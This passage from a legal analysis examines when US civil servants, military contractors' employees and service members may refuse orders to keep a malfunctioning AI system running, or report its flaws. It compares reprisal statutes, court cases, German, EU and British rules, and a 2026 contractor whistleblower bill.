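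An informal policy gives a civil servant even weaker grounds for refusing an order. Rainey argued that the phrase "a law" could cover such policies, and the Federal Circuit, in setting out his argument, described one as "falling short of a rule or regulation". The court didn't have to decide the point, but Congress then added only rules and regulations to the statute. Gershengorn and colleagues likewise said that a warning given in training was nothing like a law.

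The Board could reasonably treat an instruction as a rule only if it binds the person who receives it. An agency directive that tells operators to suspend a model when its error rate passes 5 per cent would then probably be a rule. A statement of principles under which AI should be "reliable" would not, because nobody could say which act violates it. The White House memorandum falls between the two, and an agency could strengthen its employees' position considerably by turning it into specific duties for operators.

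The caseworker may do better to rely on the regulations governing payments instead of AI policy. If those regulations require the agency to give people notice before cutting off their payments, an order to cut them off without notice violates the regulations, whether a person or a model picked the names.

### Special Counsel, Board and court

An employee who has suffered reprisal for refusing an order usually starts with the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates violations of personnel law. The office can ask the employing agency to correct the reprisal, and can take the case to the Board if the agency won't. If the office closes the case, or does not decide within 120 days to seek a remedy, employees can take the case to the Board themselves. Employees facing dismissal, demotion or a long suspension can often appeal to the Board directly and raise the refusal there.

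The Board can order reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. An employee who loses has 60 days to appeal to the Federal Circuit or, for this kind of claim, to another federal appeals court with jurisdiction. The appeal ruling in Rainey's case came more than two and a half years after he lost his duties, and he never got a full hearing on the facts.

Some civil servants cannot use this route. The text of section 2302 that the House committee printed excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, among others. Many of the government's AI operators presumably work in those agencies. Even advocates of the right can overlook the exclusion. Gotbaum and O'Keefe open with an FBI supervisor who resigned after superiors told her to stop an investigation. They write that she had another option, but she probably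 did not, because the FBI is excluded.

Few of the employees whom the statute does cover seem to know about it. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) found no description of the right to refuse on the websites of the major federal unions, and reports that even some lawyers who represent federal employees had not heard of it. It adds that many people cannot afford to go without pay while they wait for reinstatement. Gotbaum and O'Keefe give the example of employees at the Social Security Administration who feared dismissal and kept giving the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, access to records after a court had prohibited it.

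### How far the remedy works in 2026

The officials who decide these cases no longer have secure jobs. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the president may, with few exceptions, fire the heads of independent agencies without cause. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the Court declined the next day to hear a case brought by a Board member whom the president had fired. A civil servant who refuses an order from the administration as illegal may therefore have to defend the refusal to officials whom the president can fire. Gotbaum and O'Keefe correctly note that *Slaughter* neither repeals the Follow the Rules Act nor entitles anyone to give illegal orders, but the Act is less reassuring when its enforcers can lose their jobs for displeasing the president.

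In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued a final rule that lets agencies dismiss some career employees at will, with no appeal to the Board. The rule creates Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that influence policy. The office expected about 50,000 posts, roughly 2 per cent of the workforce, to move into the category, and the president decides which ones. The rule directs agencies to set up their own protections against reprisal, so an employee would complain to the employer instead of the Special Counsel.

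The reclassification also affects the right to disobey. Section 2302 does not cover a post that the government has excepted from the competitive service because of its "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". This exclusion applies if the post was excepted before the agency punished the employee, even if the employee refused the order while the post was still covered. An official who writes an agency's AI rules or decides which systems it may use could well hold an excepted post, while someone who watches a screen at a checkpoint is unlikely to. The reclassification therefore puts officials who could stop a system across a whole agency at greater risk than operators who could stop it only briefly.

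The administration's second argument is broader and does not depend on reclassifying employees. It argues that Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, lets the president remove certain officials regardless of what Congress has enacted. The Justice Department used this argument to dismiss two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, without notice or explanation. According to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*, the Board held that the president could remove them at will because they were "inferior officers", a constitutional category below the top presidential appointees. Ricketts (2026), writing in *Quick Take* for Justice Connection, a group that supports Justice Department employees, says that both judges are veterans and that the department apparently mistook them for probationary staff. The full Federal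 Circuit is due to hear their appeal on 10 December 2026.

Other courts have rejected the argument. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Furman (2026) ruled that the department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years. The government had argued that Congress may not restrict the removal of prosecutors because they exercise powers belonging exclusively to the president. Furman replied that nearly two centuries of Supreme Court decisions allow Congress to protect inferior officers, and he awarded Comey back pay up to the date she apparently took another job. The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026) reports that the department plans to appeal. In November the federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on firing the director of Voice of America, which Judge Pillard found consistent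 with Article II in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (2026). On 4 December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that another dismissed immigration judge could proceed with a lawsuit.

Even if the administration wins, its argument should not cover most AI operators. The Constitution distinguishes officers, who exercise significant government authority in a continuing position, from ordinary employees. A caseworker using a fraud model, or the civil servant at the checkpoint, looks much more like an employee. But an administrative judge who uses AI to help decide claims, or an official with the power to approve or suspend a system, may be an officer.

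### Liz Oyer's refusal

The Justice Department cited Article II when it fired Elizabeth Oyer, its pardon attorney from 2022 to 2025, after she refused two requests. *Former US pardon attorney Liz Oyer sues DOJ for unlawful firing* (Rosenzweig-Ziff, 2026) reports her allegation that officials asked her to recommend restoring the gun rights of the actor Mel Gibson, a supporter of President Trump, despite her concerns about his history of domestic violence. She refused, and also refused a request from the deputy attorney general's staff. Security officers then handed her termination papers.

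She appealed to the Board in April 2025, and an administrative judge dismissed the appeal. In September 2026 she sued in federal court in Washington, asking it to declare the dismissal unlawful and to restore her federal service and pay. She now calls the Board "a dead end" (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*).

Oyer's claim would be difficult even before a fully independent Board. Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general and now attorney general, told senators that he had known nothing about the Gibson matter when he fired her and that her advice to President Biden on commuting sentences was part of the reason. Oyer said the next day that she had never heard this explanation. In an ordinary case under the right to disobey, once she had shown that her refusal contributed to the dismissal, the department would have to defend its explanation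 with clear and convincing evidence. If Article II allows dismissal for any reason, the department needs no explanation.

It is also unclear what law Oyer would have broken by obeying. A recommendation expresses a professional judgement, and signing one she disagreed with may have been dishonest without being illegal. AI operators could easily be in the same position. If a manager asks an engineer to sign a statement that a model is ready for use when it isn't, the engineer has an excellent reason to refuse but may have no statute or regulation to cite.

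### The case for easier removal

The administration appeals to democratic accountability. It argues that voters choose a president to run the executive branch, and cannot judge the results fairly if career officials can block the president's policies and keep their posts. The January 2025 executive order behind Schedule Policy/Career requires employees to implement the administration's policies faithfully, but not to support the president personally or politically. The administration also argues that the old procedures failed. In an April 2025 fact sheet, the White House cited a survey in which only 41 per cent of federal supervisors were confident that they could remove an employee for insubordination or serious misconduct. The new rule prohibits loyalty tests and political patronage.

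Critics reply with the history that Furman recounts in the Comey ruling. For much of the nineteenth century, federal workers were replaced when a new party took power, and Congress began to dismantle that system in 1883 because party service had counted for more than competence. Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, argues that a government win in the *Jackler* case could leave some career employees with fewer rights than private workers, whom employers may dismiss without a reason but not for an illegal one. Candela has a stake in the outcome as a Justice Department lawyer who was fired in 2025 and has an appeal pending.

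The argument from accountability has force for officials who shape policy, but much less for operators who refuse illegal orders, because the right to disobey never allowed anyone to block a policy they merely disliked. An operator who switched off a lawful system in protest could already be dismissed. Easier removal mainly affects operators who were right about the law, since an agency that doesn't have to give a reason can punish them for refusing without admitting it.

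### Germany, the EU and Britain

Other civil services rely less on refusal and more on making superiors answer an objection. Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act makes civil servants personally responsible for the legality of their official acts and obliges them to raise doubts about an order immediately with their direct superior. If that superior upholds the order and the doubts remain, they must go to the next superior up. If the second superior also confirms it, they must carry it out but are no longer responsible for it, and they can demand the confirmation in writing. They must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity, or if they can recognise that it would be a crime or a regulatory offence.

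A German civil servant can therefore be wrong about the law without much risk, as long as they object and then comply. In the checkpoint example, the procedure would also force a second official to consider the false flags and perhaps sign a paper about them. Its weakness is that the person who has watched the software fail is then no longer responsible for what it does next.

Article 21a of the EU Staff Regulations, which covers officials of the EU's own institutions, sets out a similar escalation procedure but applies it to more kinds of orders. An official must raise an order that seems irregular or likely to cause "serious difficulties", even if it may be legal. If the official objects in writing, the superior must reply in writing. The official can then take the question one level higher, and must obey if that level confirms the order in writing, unless the order is manifestly illegal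 or breaches "the relevant safety standards". The article also forbids the institution to penalise anyone for objecting.

The safety exception is the most useful of these rules for an official who runs a dangerous machine, because the official doesn't have to show that a technical fault breaks the law. How much it would help with AI depends on whether relevant safety standards exist. Many standards cover robot arms, but there may be none that a court would recognise for software that sorts visa applications.

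Britain's Civil Service Code requires civil servants to comply with the law. If an instruction conflicts with the Code, they can raise it with a line manager or a nominated officer and then complain to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator. If that doesn't resolve the matter and they still feel unable to carry out the instruction, the Code requires them to resign.

British civil servants have also disputed what counts as law under their Code. In 2024 their union, the FDA, asked the High Court whether officials would breach the Code by obeying a minister who chose to disregard an interim order of the European Court of Human Rights against a deportation to Rwanda. The court held that they would not, because Parliament had given the minister that choice. As in Rainey's case, the officials could point to a legal obligation on the government, but it did not justify their refusing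 the order.

### The civil servant at the desk

If the civil servant at the checkpoint is a civilian employee of the US Department of Defense, outside the excluded intelligence agencies, their refusal to keep the system on is not protected unless they name the law, rule or regulation that keeping it on would violate.

On the first morning, the order probably doesn't require the civil servant to break a law, since the threat classifier's mistakes about bread vans don't make the software illegal. The White House memorandum is unlikely to help, because a threat classifier on a military base probably falls within its exemption for national security systems. If the civil servant refuses anyway and the department suspends them, the Board would most likely treat the case much as the courts treated Parbs's.

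The civil servant would also have a better chance if a binding instruction required the shutdown or if obeying the order endangered life. If the base's written procedures require the operator to take the software offline after ten false flags in a day, an order to leave it on after the eleventh would require the operator personally to break what is arguably a rule. If the guards have orders to shoot at flagged vehicles without checking them, sending another flag could make the civil servant a participant in a killing, and the relevant law would then be criminal law. Even the senior executives who opposed a broad right to disobey in 1987 made an exception for threats to life.

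Short of that, the civil servant would do well to report the false flags, as the soldier should, and to borrow the German procedure, which no American rule forbids. Under that procedure, the civil servant names the provision that seems to apply, asks for the order in writing, and goes one level higher if the answer is unsatisfactory. This puts the reason for a refusal on record before any punishment, which Fisher's case suggests is worth doing, and lets the department correct the civil servant if they have misread the provision.

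Even if the refusal is justified and the department is not allowed to punish it, the watch officer can ask whether the contractor's employee could start early.

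## Refusing an instruction as a contractor's employee

The watch officer can ask a contractor's employee to come in early, but only the company can require it. The government has bought a service, and the company decides who provides it and instructs them. An employee who refers the watch officer's request to the site manager usually hasn't disobeyed anyone. If the employee refuses the site manager, however, the company may fire them and send them home, because private employers in the United States can dismiss people for refusing almost any instruction.

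### How a government instruction reaches the employee

Suppose the contract lets the company take the software offline when it malfunctions, and the government now wants it left on. The contracting officer can order that change. Standard federal contracts let the officer make many changes without the company's consent and settle the price later, and they require the company to keep working while it disputes them. When the site manager passes the order on to the operator, it becomes the employer's instruction, and private employment law largely determines what happens to an operator who refuses it.

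Contractors deployed with US forces also have to follow some military orders. The Department of Defense's standard contract clause for them requires the company to ensure that its staff comply with the combatant commander's orders, including those on security, safety and force protection. A combatant commander commands US forces across a region and is many ranks above the watch officer. But if that commander has issued a standing order against disabling security systems at base gates, the watch officer can cite it, and the company has already agreed to follow it.

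The same clause lets the contracting officer direct the company to remove and replace, at its own expense, anyone who jeopardises or interferes with the mission. Officials who want to remove an operator who refuses an instruction therefore need only persuade the contracting officer, even if they can't dismiss the operator themselves.

### When criminal law reaches a contractor

Refusing an employer's instruction is not normally a crime, but contractors in a war zone can come under military law. Article 2(a)(10) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice applies the Code to people "serving with or accompanying an armed force in the field" during a declared war or a contingency operation, roughly one in which US forces may face hostilities. Before Congress added contingency operations in 2006, the provision applied only in "time of war". The military's highest court ruled during the Vietnam conflict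 that this meant only declared wars, so for decades the provision covered almost nobody.

The Army used the new wording in 2008 against Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter working for a contractor in Iraq, after he stabbed another interpreter. He pleaded guilty to lesser offences, and the military's highest court upheld his conviction in 2012, partly because Ali, a citizen of Iraq and Canada, was a foreigner tried for conduct abroad. The court did not decide whether the Constitution allows the military to try an American contractor the same way.

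Even where the Code applies, a prosecutor would struggle to convict a contractor's employee of disobeying the watch officer. Article 90 requires the order to come from the accused's superior commissioned officer, and a civilian outside the chain of command arguably has none. Article 92 requires the accused to have a duty to obey the order, and the employee normally owes that duty to the company instead. Ignoring a general order that applies to everyone on the base is riskier, because such an order can create the duty without being given to the employee personally.

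Under the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000, contractors can be tried in ordinary federal court for conduct abroad that would carry more than a year in prison on US federal territory. The Act covers people employed by or accompanying the armed forces, including employees of Defense Department contractors and subcontractors, but not nationals or ordinary residents of the host country. In 2004, Congress extended it to other agencies' contractors when their work supports the Defense Department's mission. Prosecutors relied on that extension after guards from the security company Blackwater shot civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007. A jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

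The Act applies to serious crimes such as manslaughter and fraud. An operator who carries out an instruction to commit such a crime can face prison, and the employer's instruction generally does not excuse it. Federal law does not make it a crime for a civilian simply to disobey a supervisor. The contractor's employee therefore has good reason to refuse an order to take part in an unlawful killing, but the threat of prosecution does not protect the employee from being fired for refusing.

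### Employment at will

In every US state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so either side can end it at any time, for any legal reason or none. A union agreement or an individual contract may require the employer to show cause, but many contractors' employees have neither. Under the default rule, a company can dismiss an operator for switching off a faulty system.

Most states make an exception to at-will employment when a dismissal violates public policy, and the classic example is firing someone for refusing to commit a crime. In *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), a man employed by a union in California said that his employer had told him to lie to a committee of the state legislature. He told the truth and was fired. The court let him sue because allowing employers to fire people for refusing to commit perjury would undermine the law against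 perjury.

The exception varies widely from state to state. Texas adopted a narrow version in *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985). Michael Hauck, a deckhand, said that his employer had told him to pump the boat's bilges into the water. He had seen a notice on board that this was illegal, and the Coast Guard confirmed it when he telephoned. He refused, and the company dismissed him, saying that he had neglected other duties. The Texas Supreme Court allowed him to take his claim to trial, but it limited the exception to people dismissed solely for refusing to commit an act carrying criminal penalties. An operator who refuses to falsify a safety log and has also been late twice could have trouble proving that the refusal was the only reason for the dismissal. New York's highest court declined to create a general exception.

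An operator who distrusts a model has an even weaker claim if nothing illegal is involved. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, objected to developing a children's medicine that contained a large dose of saccharin, which was then suspected of causing cancer. She left after the company took her off the project. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code of ethics might sometimes protect a refusal. But it ruled against her because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research, nobody was going to give the medicine to patients without regulatory approval, and experts could reasonably disagree about the risk. A company defending its classifier would also argue that experts could reasonably disagree about the risk, but the comparison fails if the classifier is already in use at a gate.

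When a contractor's employee abroad refuses an instruction, the first dispute may be over which state's law applies. The company could have its head office in Virginia while the employee's home is in Texas and the base is in neither state, and the employment contract often names a state whose law governs it. An operator given an instruction during a shift is unlikely to research which law applies before deciding whether to refuse.

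### Danger to the worker and danger to others

American workers have a limited right to refuse dangerous work under a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12. It protects an employee who refuses in good faith to face a real danger of death or serious injury when there is no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person must also see the danger, and there must be too little time to fix it through the usual channels, such as calling an inspector. Where possible, the employee must first ask the employer to correct the problem.

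The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers at an Ohio factory had refused to step onto a wire screen that hung high above the floor to catch falling parts. Less than two weeks earlier, another worker had fallen through the screen and died. The foreman sent the two workers home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company reprimanded them. The Court found the regulation consistent with the Occupational Safety and Health Act because Congress was unlikely to have meant workers to choose between their jobs and their lives.

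The danger has to threaten the employee who refuses. A technician could refuse to enter a robot's enclosure if the robot's vision system has stopped detecting people and the supervisor won't shut it down. A nurse could not rely on the regulation to refuse to follow a model that recommends sending seriously ill patients home, however many patients are at risk. The regulation is limited in this way because Congress passed the Act behind it to make workplaces safe for workers. Other laws deal with patients, customers and passers-by, but few of them protect an employee who refuses to endanger these people.

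Trucking is an exception, because federal law protects a driver who refuses to operate a commercial vehicle out of a reasonable fear that its unsafe condition will seriously injure the driver "or the public". A human safety driver in a self-driving truck could therefore refuse to set off with a faulty perception system, even if only other road users were likely to get hurt. British law gives similar protection to employees generally. The Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from what they reasonably believed was serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public, in the case of a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat.

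The American regulation doesn't protect the operator in the checkpoint case, because the false flags endanger drivers, and perhaps the guards who confront them, but not the operator. The Act also generally doesn't apply to workplaces in foreign countries.

### What the contractor reprisal statutes cover

Congress has given contractor employees stronger protection for reporting. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers work for the Department of Defense and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 sets similar rules for contractors of other agencies. Section 4701 began in 1986 with employees of the department's main contractors. It now also covers employees of subcontractors and grant recipients, and personal services contractors, who work under a contract much as if they were government staff.

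The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a contract or grant
- gross waste of the agency's money
- abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The last category suits AI operators best because it doesn't require a broken rule or a danger to the employee. An operator who is wrong about the danger is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

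The report must also go to someone on the statute's list, which includes members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement officials and the government employees who oversee the contract. A report made within the company must go to someone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. The site manager may qualify. The watch officer is the obvious person to tell but probably doesn't qualify, because commanding a shift at the gate isn't overseeing the contract.

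An employee who suffers reprisal has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. Unless the complaint is frivolous or falls outside the statute, the inspector general investigates and normally reports within 180 days. The employee can agree to extend this by up to 180 days. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. A successful employee can get the job back, with compensation, back pay and legal costs, and the agency can go to court if the company doesn't comply. If the agency denies relief, or hasn't decided within 210 days of the complaint (longer if there was an extension), the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

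Being able to go to court matters because the agency is also the company's customer. If agency officials wanted the system left running, the agency head has an awkward decision to make about an operator who reported the system. In court, as in the inspector general's investigation, the company must meet the same clear-and-convincing standard of proof as a federal agency accused of reprisal.

The statute protects employees from reprisal "for disclosing" information but does not mention refusing an instruction. *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2023* (2024), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on an earlier bill, listed protection for refusing illegal orders among the rights that other workers had and contractor employees lacked. An employee could argue that a refusal with reasons is a disclosure, since it tells the company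 what is wrong. That argument might protect the explanation, but the company could answer that it welcomed the explanation and dismissed the employee for refusing the instruction. The refusal would help the company prove that it would have dismissed the employee even without the explanation.

Section 4701 preserves any rights an employee has under other laws, so an operator dismissed for refusing to commit a crime can still bring a state claim. The operator might bring a section 4701 claim over the report as well as a state claim over the refusal.

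### Two gaps in the current protection

Both statutes exclude intelligence work. Section 4701 does not apply to intelligence agencies, including those within the Department of Defense, such as the National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite imagery. It also does not protect a disclosure by an employee of their contractors if the disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities or the employee learned the information while working for one. Another law gives these workers narrower protection for reports through approved channels. A contractor who checks a model's labels on satellite images may therefore have fewer rights than one who watches cameras at a gate, although errors in either job could endanger the wrong people.

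The other gap concerns officials who request reprisals. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Enhancements to DoD Contractor Whistleblower Protections* tells workers that the law protects them from reprisals requested by executive branch officials. But the statute makes an exception when the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" (an instruction the company must follow) and is within the official's authority. A contracting officer could perhaps give such an instruction by using the power to remove people from a deployed workforce. The Senate committee cites a 2019 case in which the State Department's inspector general found that a government employee had directed a contractor to remove someone.

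### The bill that would protect refusals

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would amend both statutes. Senator Gary Peters first introduced it in 2023. A Senate committee approved a revised version 11–0 in 2024, but it did not become law. The Senate passed a new version, S. 4631, by unanimous consent on 21 May 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) prints its text. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, introduced it with the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer.

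Both versions prohibit reprisal against people who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation "related to any contract, subcontract, grant, or subgrant". They differ mainly in how they treat intelligence contractors.

| | Current law | Senate version, May 2026 | House version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an illegal order | not mentioned | protected | protected |
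| Contractors themselves, including sole traders | generally not covered | covered | covered |
| Intelligence contractors | excluded | covered | excluded |
| Agreements to arbitrate future disputes | can keep a case out of court, under a 2020 appeals court ruling | cannot waive the right to go to court | cannot waive the right to go to court |
| Reprisal at an official's request | prohibited, unless the official has authority to require it | outside any official's authority | outside any official's authority |

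The new term "protected individual" replaces "employee" and includes current employees, former employees who reported or refused before they left, people performing personal services, and the contractors and subcontractors themselves. The Senate committee explained that the earlier bill would reach individual contractors and business owners, so that protection would no longer depend on having an employer. The remedies fit these people less well because nearly all are orders to a contractor or grant recipient, such as an order to reinstate someone. If the government punishes a company by ending its contract, the bill adds no order requiring the government to restore the contract.

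The arbitration provision responds to *Robertson v. Intratek Computer*, a 2020 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Under current law, no agreement can waive an employee's "rights and remedies", but the court held that a whistleblower's earlier agreement to arbitrate disputes was enforceable, so the case could go to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. The bill adds the word "forum" to the list of things an employee can't sign away and expressly mentions arbitration agreements. Many people sign such agreements on their first day of work, before any dispute arises.

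Both versions also state that officials have no authority to request a reprisal, and they let the agency head propose discipline for any official who does. Section 4701 already allows an agency head to consider disciplining Defense Department officials, so the more important change is removing the exception for mandatory requests. A company could no longer defend a reprisal by saying the contracting officer had required it.

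Supporters in Congress mainly cite fraud and waste. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Representative Eric Burlison cited the housing department's inspector general, who found that weak protection discouraged contractors from coming forward. Representative Suhas Subramanyam noted that millions of contractors do critical government work, and welcomed the protection for people who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Neither member mentioned AI. The Congressional Budget Office expected the 2024 version of the bill to cost the government less than $500,000 over about five years, which suggests it did not expect many cases.

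### What the refusal clause would leave out

The clause resembles the civil servant's right to disobey and has the same weakness. An employee who makes a reasonable mistake about the law is still protected for reporting, but can lose protection for refusing.

Unlike the civil servant's version, the clause applies only if the law, rule or regulation is "related to" a contract or grant. Purchasing rules plainly are, but a general criminal law against manslaughter is not obviously related to a contract, even if someone breaks it while performing one. A court might read "related to" as limiting only "regulation", or might accept that a contract requiring staff to follow the law of war makes that law related to the contract. Congress surely did not intend to protect someone who refuses to falsify an invoice but not someone who refuses to help kill a driver. A company's lawyers could still argue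 that the wording leaves the second person unprotected.

A contract term alone probably does not protect an employee who refuses an order to violate it. Suppose the contract requires operators to suspend the software after ten false flags. An order to ignore that limit would breach the contract, but a private agreement is not normally a law, rule or regulation. An agency that wants contractor employees to be able to refuse such an order safely should put the limit in a regulation.

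### The vote in the House

FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted after the July vote that the House and Senate still had to settle their differences, including coverage of intelligence contractors. On 30 November the House took up S. 4631 with an amendment. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that members of both parties spoke for the bill and that it won a voice vote. Representative Glenn Grothman, the bill's manager, then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the decision.

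The objection does not necessarily signal opposition, because a bill's own manager can use it to get a recorded vote. Burlison did this in July with a different bill that he supported. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed the postponed vote, which needed a two-thirds majority, for 1 December.

Neither the listing nor the account of the debate gives the vote's outcome or the amendment's wording, so it is uncertain whether the refusal clause survived. Dropping it would be surprising, because both chambers had already passed it in identical words. The amendment more likely deals with intelligence contractors, where the two versions differed. If the House approves an amended bill, the Senate must accept the changes before the president can sign it. The bill expires if the chambers haven't agreed by the end of this Congress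 in early January 2027.

### Two more shifts at the checkpoint

On the first morning, the contractor's employee can lawfully refer the watch officer to the site manager, unless a combatant commander's order already covers the system. Once the site manager confirms the instruction, the employee has hardly any protection for refusing, because searching a bread van at the gate isn't a crime and the employee at the screen is not in danger. The new bill probably wouldn't help, because leaving the software on doesn't yet violate any law related to the contract. The company can dismiss the employee, and may well do so to keep its customer.

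Unlike the soldier, the employee can resign without committing desertion. Resigning may mean losing a completion bonus and waiting for a seat on a plane, and it leaves the system running.

If the guards have orders to shoot at flagged vehicles without checking them, and the employee knows about the weeks of false flags, the criminal law becomes the stronger reason to refuse. Like the civil servant, the employee could be participating in a killing by sending another flag, and a federal prosecutor could bring the case in the United States. Most states' public policy exceptions also protect employees who refuse to commit a serious crime. Even then, a court may take years to decide whether the company owed the employee anything for the dismissal.

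The employee is better protected when reporting the false flags than when refusing an instruction, and so should report them first. A dated message to the contracting officer's representative, describing the danger to drivers, fits the statute far better than an argument with the watch officer. If the company dismisses the employee the following week, the timing will support a claim of reprisal. The company might still argue that section 4701 does not apply to events abroad, because Congress didn't expressly say that it does.

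The freelancer must first show that the statute applies, because it protects a subcontractor's employees and the freelancer is nominally self-employed. A court may look past that label. Someone who works set shifts at the company's desk, on its equipment and under its supervisor, can reasonably argue that they are an employee. The bill would make this argument less important because it would cover subcontractors themselves. That term seems to include a one-person business, although the bill does not specify how far down a chain of subcontracts it applies.

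Even with the bill in force, the freelancer would have to prove why the work stopped. A subcontractor that dismisses an employee usually has to tell them, and often gives a reason, but it can stop offering shifts to a freelancer on a day rate without saying anything. The freelancer would need some record that the subcontractor had meant to offer more shifts and changed its plans after the report or the refusal.

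## Reporting a flaw: what counts, who may be told and what protection follows

Reporting the false flags is safer than refusing to keep the system on, but the law doesn't protect every report. An operator who writes only that a model is often wrong may have no protection, even if the claim is true and important. The operator may be well protected if the report also describes how the errors affected people and goes to the right official.

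### What a report has to show

The main provision for US civil servants, section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, a substantial and specific danger to the public, or a violation of a law, rule or regulation. The contractor statutes do the same, and the statute for service members uses much the same list. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew, or could easily have found out, could have reached the same conclusion.

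The list doesn't mention accuracy, and no general US law requires government software to be accurate. An operator who alleges a violation of law therefore has to connect the errors to a provision they violate. A hiring model that rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men may violate discrimination law, but one that rejects qualified people at random probably doesn't violate any law.

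The White House's 2025 memorandum on AI binds agencies, not individual caseworkers, so it is more useful for reporting than for refusing. A report can concern anyone's violation. If the memorandum counts as a rule, a caseworker who learns that a fraud model never had the required tests can report the agency. The caseworker's belief that the agency broke the rule may have been reasonable even if an official had quietly waived the tests.

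Gross mismanagement is harder to show. The Merit Systems Protection Board describes it as conduct that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to an agency's ability to do its job. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the Federal Circuit added that when an employee criticises a lawful policy, the agency's error must be so serious that reasonable people could not debate it. White had criticised quality standards for the Air Force's education programmes, and he lost because reasonable people could defend them. Most decisions to use a model are easy to defend, because a manager can point out that human clerks make mistakes too, or that the model is faster and the next version will be better.

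Danger to the public must be substantial and specific. The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, who told The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was putting people at risk, for example on a busy parkway. The Federal Circuit asked how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and ruled in her favour in 2010. A report that a model miscalculates drug doses would easily pass this test, but a report that a model delays pension payments would probably fail it, even if the delays cause hardship.

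An inaccurate model may therefore meet none of the thresholds. Suppose an agency uses software to sort its post, and one letter in ten goes to the wrong office. The errors break no rule, managers can argue that the old mailroom was no better, and nobody gets hurt. A clerk who reports the error rate helps the agency, but section 2302(b)(8) would not protect the clerk from being punished for the report.

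The same problem could affect staff who work with benefits software. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Representative Nikki Budzinski said in July 2026 that some Department of Veterans Affairs employees had found that claims-processing technologies produced incorrect information. An employee who reported only that would struggle to fit the report into any category. It would help to add how many veterans lost money, which rule entitled them to it, and when management found out.

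### Whom soldiers and civil servants may tell

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988, now section 1034 of title 10, forbids anyone to restrict a service member's lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general, and forbids reprisal for them. These communications don't have to meet any threshold, so a soldier can write to an inspector general that the software seems unreliable without first working out whether the problem amounts to gross mismanagement. A threshold applies only to reports to others on the Act's list, such as a military investigator or anyone in the chain of command.

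Civil servants have a wider choice of recipients. Section 2302(b)(8) doesn't limit whom they may tell unless a statute or secrecy order protects the information from disclosure. Chambers spoke to a newspaper, and Robert MacLean, the air marshal whose case reached the Supreme Court, went to a reporter. Section 2302(b)(9)(C) also protects civil servants when they lawfully give information on any subject to an inspector general or the Special Counsel.

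| | Service member | Civil servant |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a superior | protected if the subject meets a threshold | protected if the subject meets a threshold |
| Telling an inspector general | protected whatever the subject, if lawful | protected whatever the subject, if lawful |
| Telling a member of Congress | protected whatever the subject, if lawful | protected if the subject meets a threshold |
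| Telling a journalist | not covered by the Act | protected if the subject meets a threshold and no statute or secrecy order forbids it |
| Where to complain of reprisal | an inspector general, normally within a year | the Office of Special Counsel, then the Board |
| Who decides | the secretary of the service | the Board, then a federal appeals court |

If a model merely performs badly, an inspector general is the safest person for either the soldier at the desk or the contractor's employee to tell. The soldier can also tell the watch officer, who is on the Act's list as a member of the chain of command. For the contractor's employee, the watch officer probably doesn't qualify as a recipient.

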